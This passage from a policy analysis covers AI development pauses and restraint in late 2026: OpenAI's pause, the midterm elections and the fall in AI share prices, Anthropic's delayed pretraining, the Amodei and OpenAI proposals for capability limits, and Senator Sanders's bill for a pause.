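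OpenAI resumed work after its September pause, but it also used the competitive losses from the pause to argue for more restraint by everyone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company described a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A company that loses from its own pause can therefore start again and still demand that others stop.

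### The midterms and a fall in share prices

Voters made the next push towards restraint, though mostly for reasons other than the danger of AI. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and local votes on 41 measures in ten states went heavily against data centres, according to *What a slower AI buildout may mean for markets* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Invesco. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with promises to restrict data centres, according to Mathis's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

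Two days later the share prices of companies that supply the AI industry fell sharply. Invesco reports that on November 5 shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell by more than 9%, shares in its rival AMD by more than 17%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 4.4%. President Trump wrote that day that the market had crashed because the Democrats "had a big Tuesday".

At that point almost no new restrictions had taken effect. The new governors and Congress would not take office until January, and no national law limited data centres or AI training. But investors react to restrictions they expect, so Trump's explanation was possible, and many investors seem to have accepted some version of it.

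MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a rewriting of history. They note that on October 14, three weeks before the crash, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Soon afterwards, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell by 17%, and those of similar companies also fell. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that investors were mainly reacting to the industry's overinvestment.

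The October falls show that doubts about revenue came first, but that doesn't prove those doubts caused the fall on November 5. Gartner's estimate had come out three weeks earlier, and the election was only two days earlier. But the market rose on the first day after the election, when investors already knew most of the results. Invesco suggests that relief that the results weren't disputed hid the weakness of AI infrastructure shares that day. Investors then asked what would happen if construction took much longer than planned.

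Both explanations predict that chipmakers' share prices would fall, because chipmakers lose orders whether their customers run out of money or places to build. But restrictions on new data centres should make existing ones more valuable, as Invesco notes, which would help companies that already own a lot of computing power, whereas weak demand for AI would hurt those companies too. Comparing the two groups' share prices, adjusted for how much each group depends on AI, would therefore give better evidence of the cause than the date of the fall.

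The two causes may also have worked together. If investors already feared that AI would not earn enough to repay its costs, news that data centres would take longer to build could easily have frightened them. MacCarthy and Klaus think a slowdown might even help AI developers by keeping them from building data centres that nobody needs. They also say existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Their evidence is that the share of Anthropic's tool revenue that comes from its largest model, Fable 5, has levelled off at about 11%. But Fable 5 is also Anthropic's most expensive model, so customers may want it but be unwilling to pay that much.

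Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned on November 12. The resignation had nothing to do with data centres, but someone who later remembered only that AI shares fell in the month of the election might count the loss as a cost of restricting AI.

During a real pause, opponents would have many chances to blame it for a fall in stock prices. Invesco calls November 5 the 43rd worst day for the S&P 500 in nearly 60 years, so a day at least that bad comes about every 16 months on average. At that rate, a five-year pause would include three or four such days even if it caused none of them. Bad days tend to cluster, so the number could range from none to a dozen. Supporters would find it hard to prove that the pause hadn't caused the losses or that it had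 prevented a catastrophe. Opponents could cite the date and size of the losses, but supporters would have no such figures for a catastrophe that hadn't happened.

Falling share prices can erode support for a pause faster than the gradual discovery of missing cures. Share prices change every day, which helps make the loss visible, and nobody has to show that the benefit would have arrived.

The blame did not stop the politicians who wanted limits, at least in the first month. On November 11, six days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to Mathis. He may have been responding to the election results. A recession that people blamed on restrictions would test support for limits more than one bad week did.

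### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, in a second essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The three earlier pauses, by contrast, all began after something went wrong.

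A company loses more from a delay when its competitors are close behind. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that delays for six weeks loses about half of it.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, says that Anthropic will further delay pre-training its next model if its safety work is not good enough by January. Small-scale research continues during the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable.

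But outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. OpenAI's inactivity in 2023 was hard to interpret for the same reason, since a pause and an ordinary gap between training runs look alike from outside. Another commenter replies that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay announced this publicly.

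Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence that the delay is real. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so even the blog's sceptical author believes that Anthropic postponed something. He also points out that the company kept launching products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, while it talked of slowing down.

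Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. However, an index provider was adding the company to its stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell. Investors were reacting to Amodei's statement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons. Because of the timing, those losses could be mistaken for an effect of the slowdown.

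Karpf (2026) had already argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to the first essay, that AI companies should not set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If he is right, a company's restraint will last only as long as it is commercially bearable. The January deadline will test this. If Anthropic starts training while its security still falls short, it will have reversed the delay, though outsiders may not be able to tell.

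Another of Anthropic's commitments has already weakened, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI matched the promise. Thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but writes that full access turned out to be expensive and awkward because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the promise weakened within three months, and neither fading fear nor public demand for better AI had much to do with it.

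### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

His second reason is the lost benefits that are supposed to undermine a pause. In the September essay he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Few opponents of a pause could describe the harm it could do so vividly, yet he is also one of the people who most want to slow down. He wants to slow AI to a pace he thinks will still seem fast, so patients would wait longer but not indefinitely.

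Thezvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei's answer would help predict how long people like him would support an international pause. If his objection is competition, an agreement that bound everyone would remove it. If he would still refuse, because of the medicines or because he trusts his own safety work, he would have reason to press for an early end to a pause even if everyone was obeying it.

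Amodei proposes a law that would let a public agency block the training or release of models that cross certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He would also bar companies from using a much more capable model to build its successor for an initial 60 to 90 days, with exceptions for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures for the capability levels and that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

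### OpenAI proposes limits without a referee

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Altman and Brockman think even a system that tried to do what people wanted could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

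The limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. To go past the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models do.

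Perplexity measures a model's ability rather than its danger. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who floated the idea on November 22, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. According to the report, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

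An arrangement like that would resemble the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which also relied on announcements and ended when one side stopped observing it. Amodei's version, with an agency that could block training, would be harder for a single company to abandon but would need an act of Congress.

### Sanders calls for a pause

On December 2 Senator Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Only a president has the power to declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The speech began an attempt to revive a bill he and Representative Greg Casar had announced in September.

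Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also halt development of the most advanced systems not covered by that ban until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. New systems would then need federal approval. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

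The two parts would probably differ greatly in durability. The pause would end when the department issued its rules, a procedural condition like the one for gain-of-function research. An administration that disliked the pause could end it by issuing weak rules, while a slow one could leave developers waiting for years. The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so ending it would take another law. It comes closest to the indefinite restriction that Matthew Barnett fears.

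Sanders also anticipated the charge that the danger was exaggerated. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". After five years without a disaster, that position may be easier to defend than a confident prediction of one, because those years don't contradict it. But it is weaker when a pause has a visible downside, because his listeners may ask how much they should give up for safety.

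That December, Sanders cited recent events as well as distant dangers. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he pointed to disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and to a British statement that AI-assisted cyberattacks in November had outnumbered those of the previous six months. He also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had restricted data centres, more than Invesco's total of 41 measures.

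The incoming Congress is more favourable to the data-centre bill, but passing it would still not be easy. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats, with whom Sanders votes, 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat agreed. Many Democrats would not, since some moderates had already attacked the bill.

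Congress may find narrower measures easier to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a frontier AI bill to make companies report more safety incidents and undergo audits when their AI systems help build new ones. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Disclosure and audits would cost AI companies far less than a halt to training, and investors would have much less reason to blame Congress the next time share prices fall.
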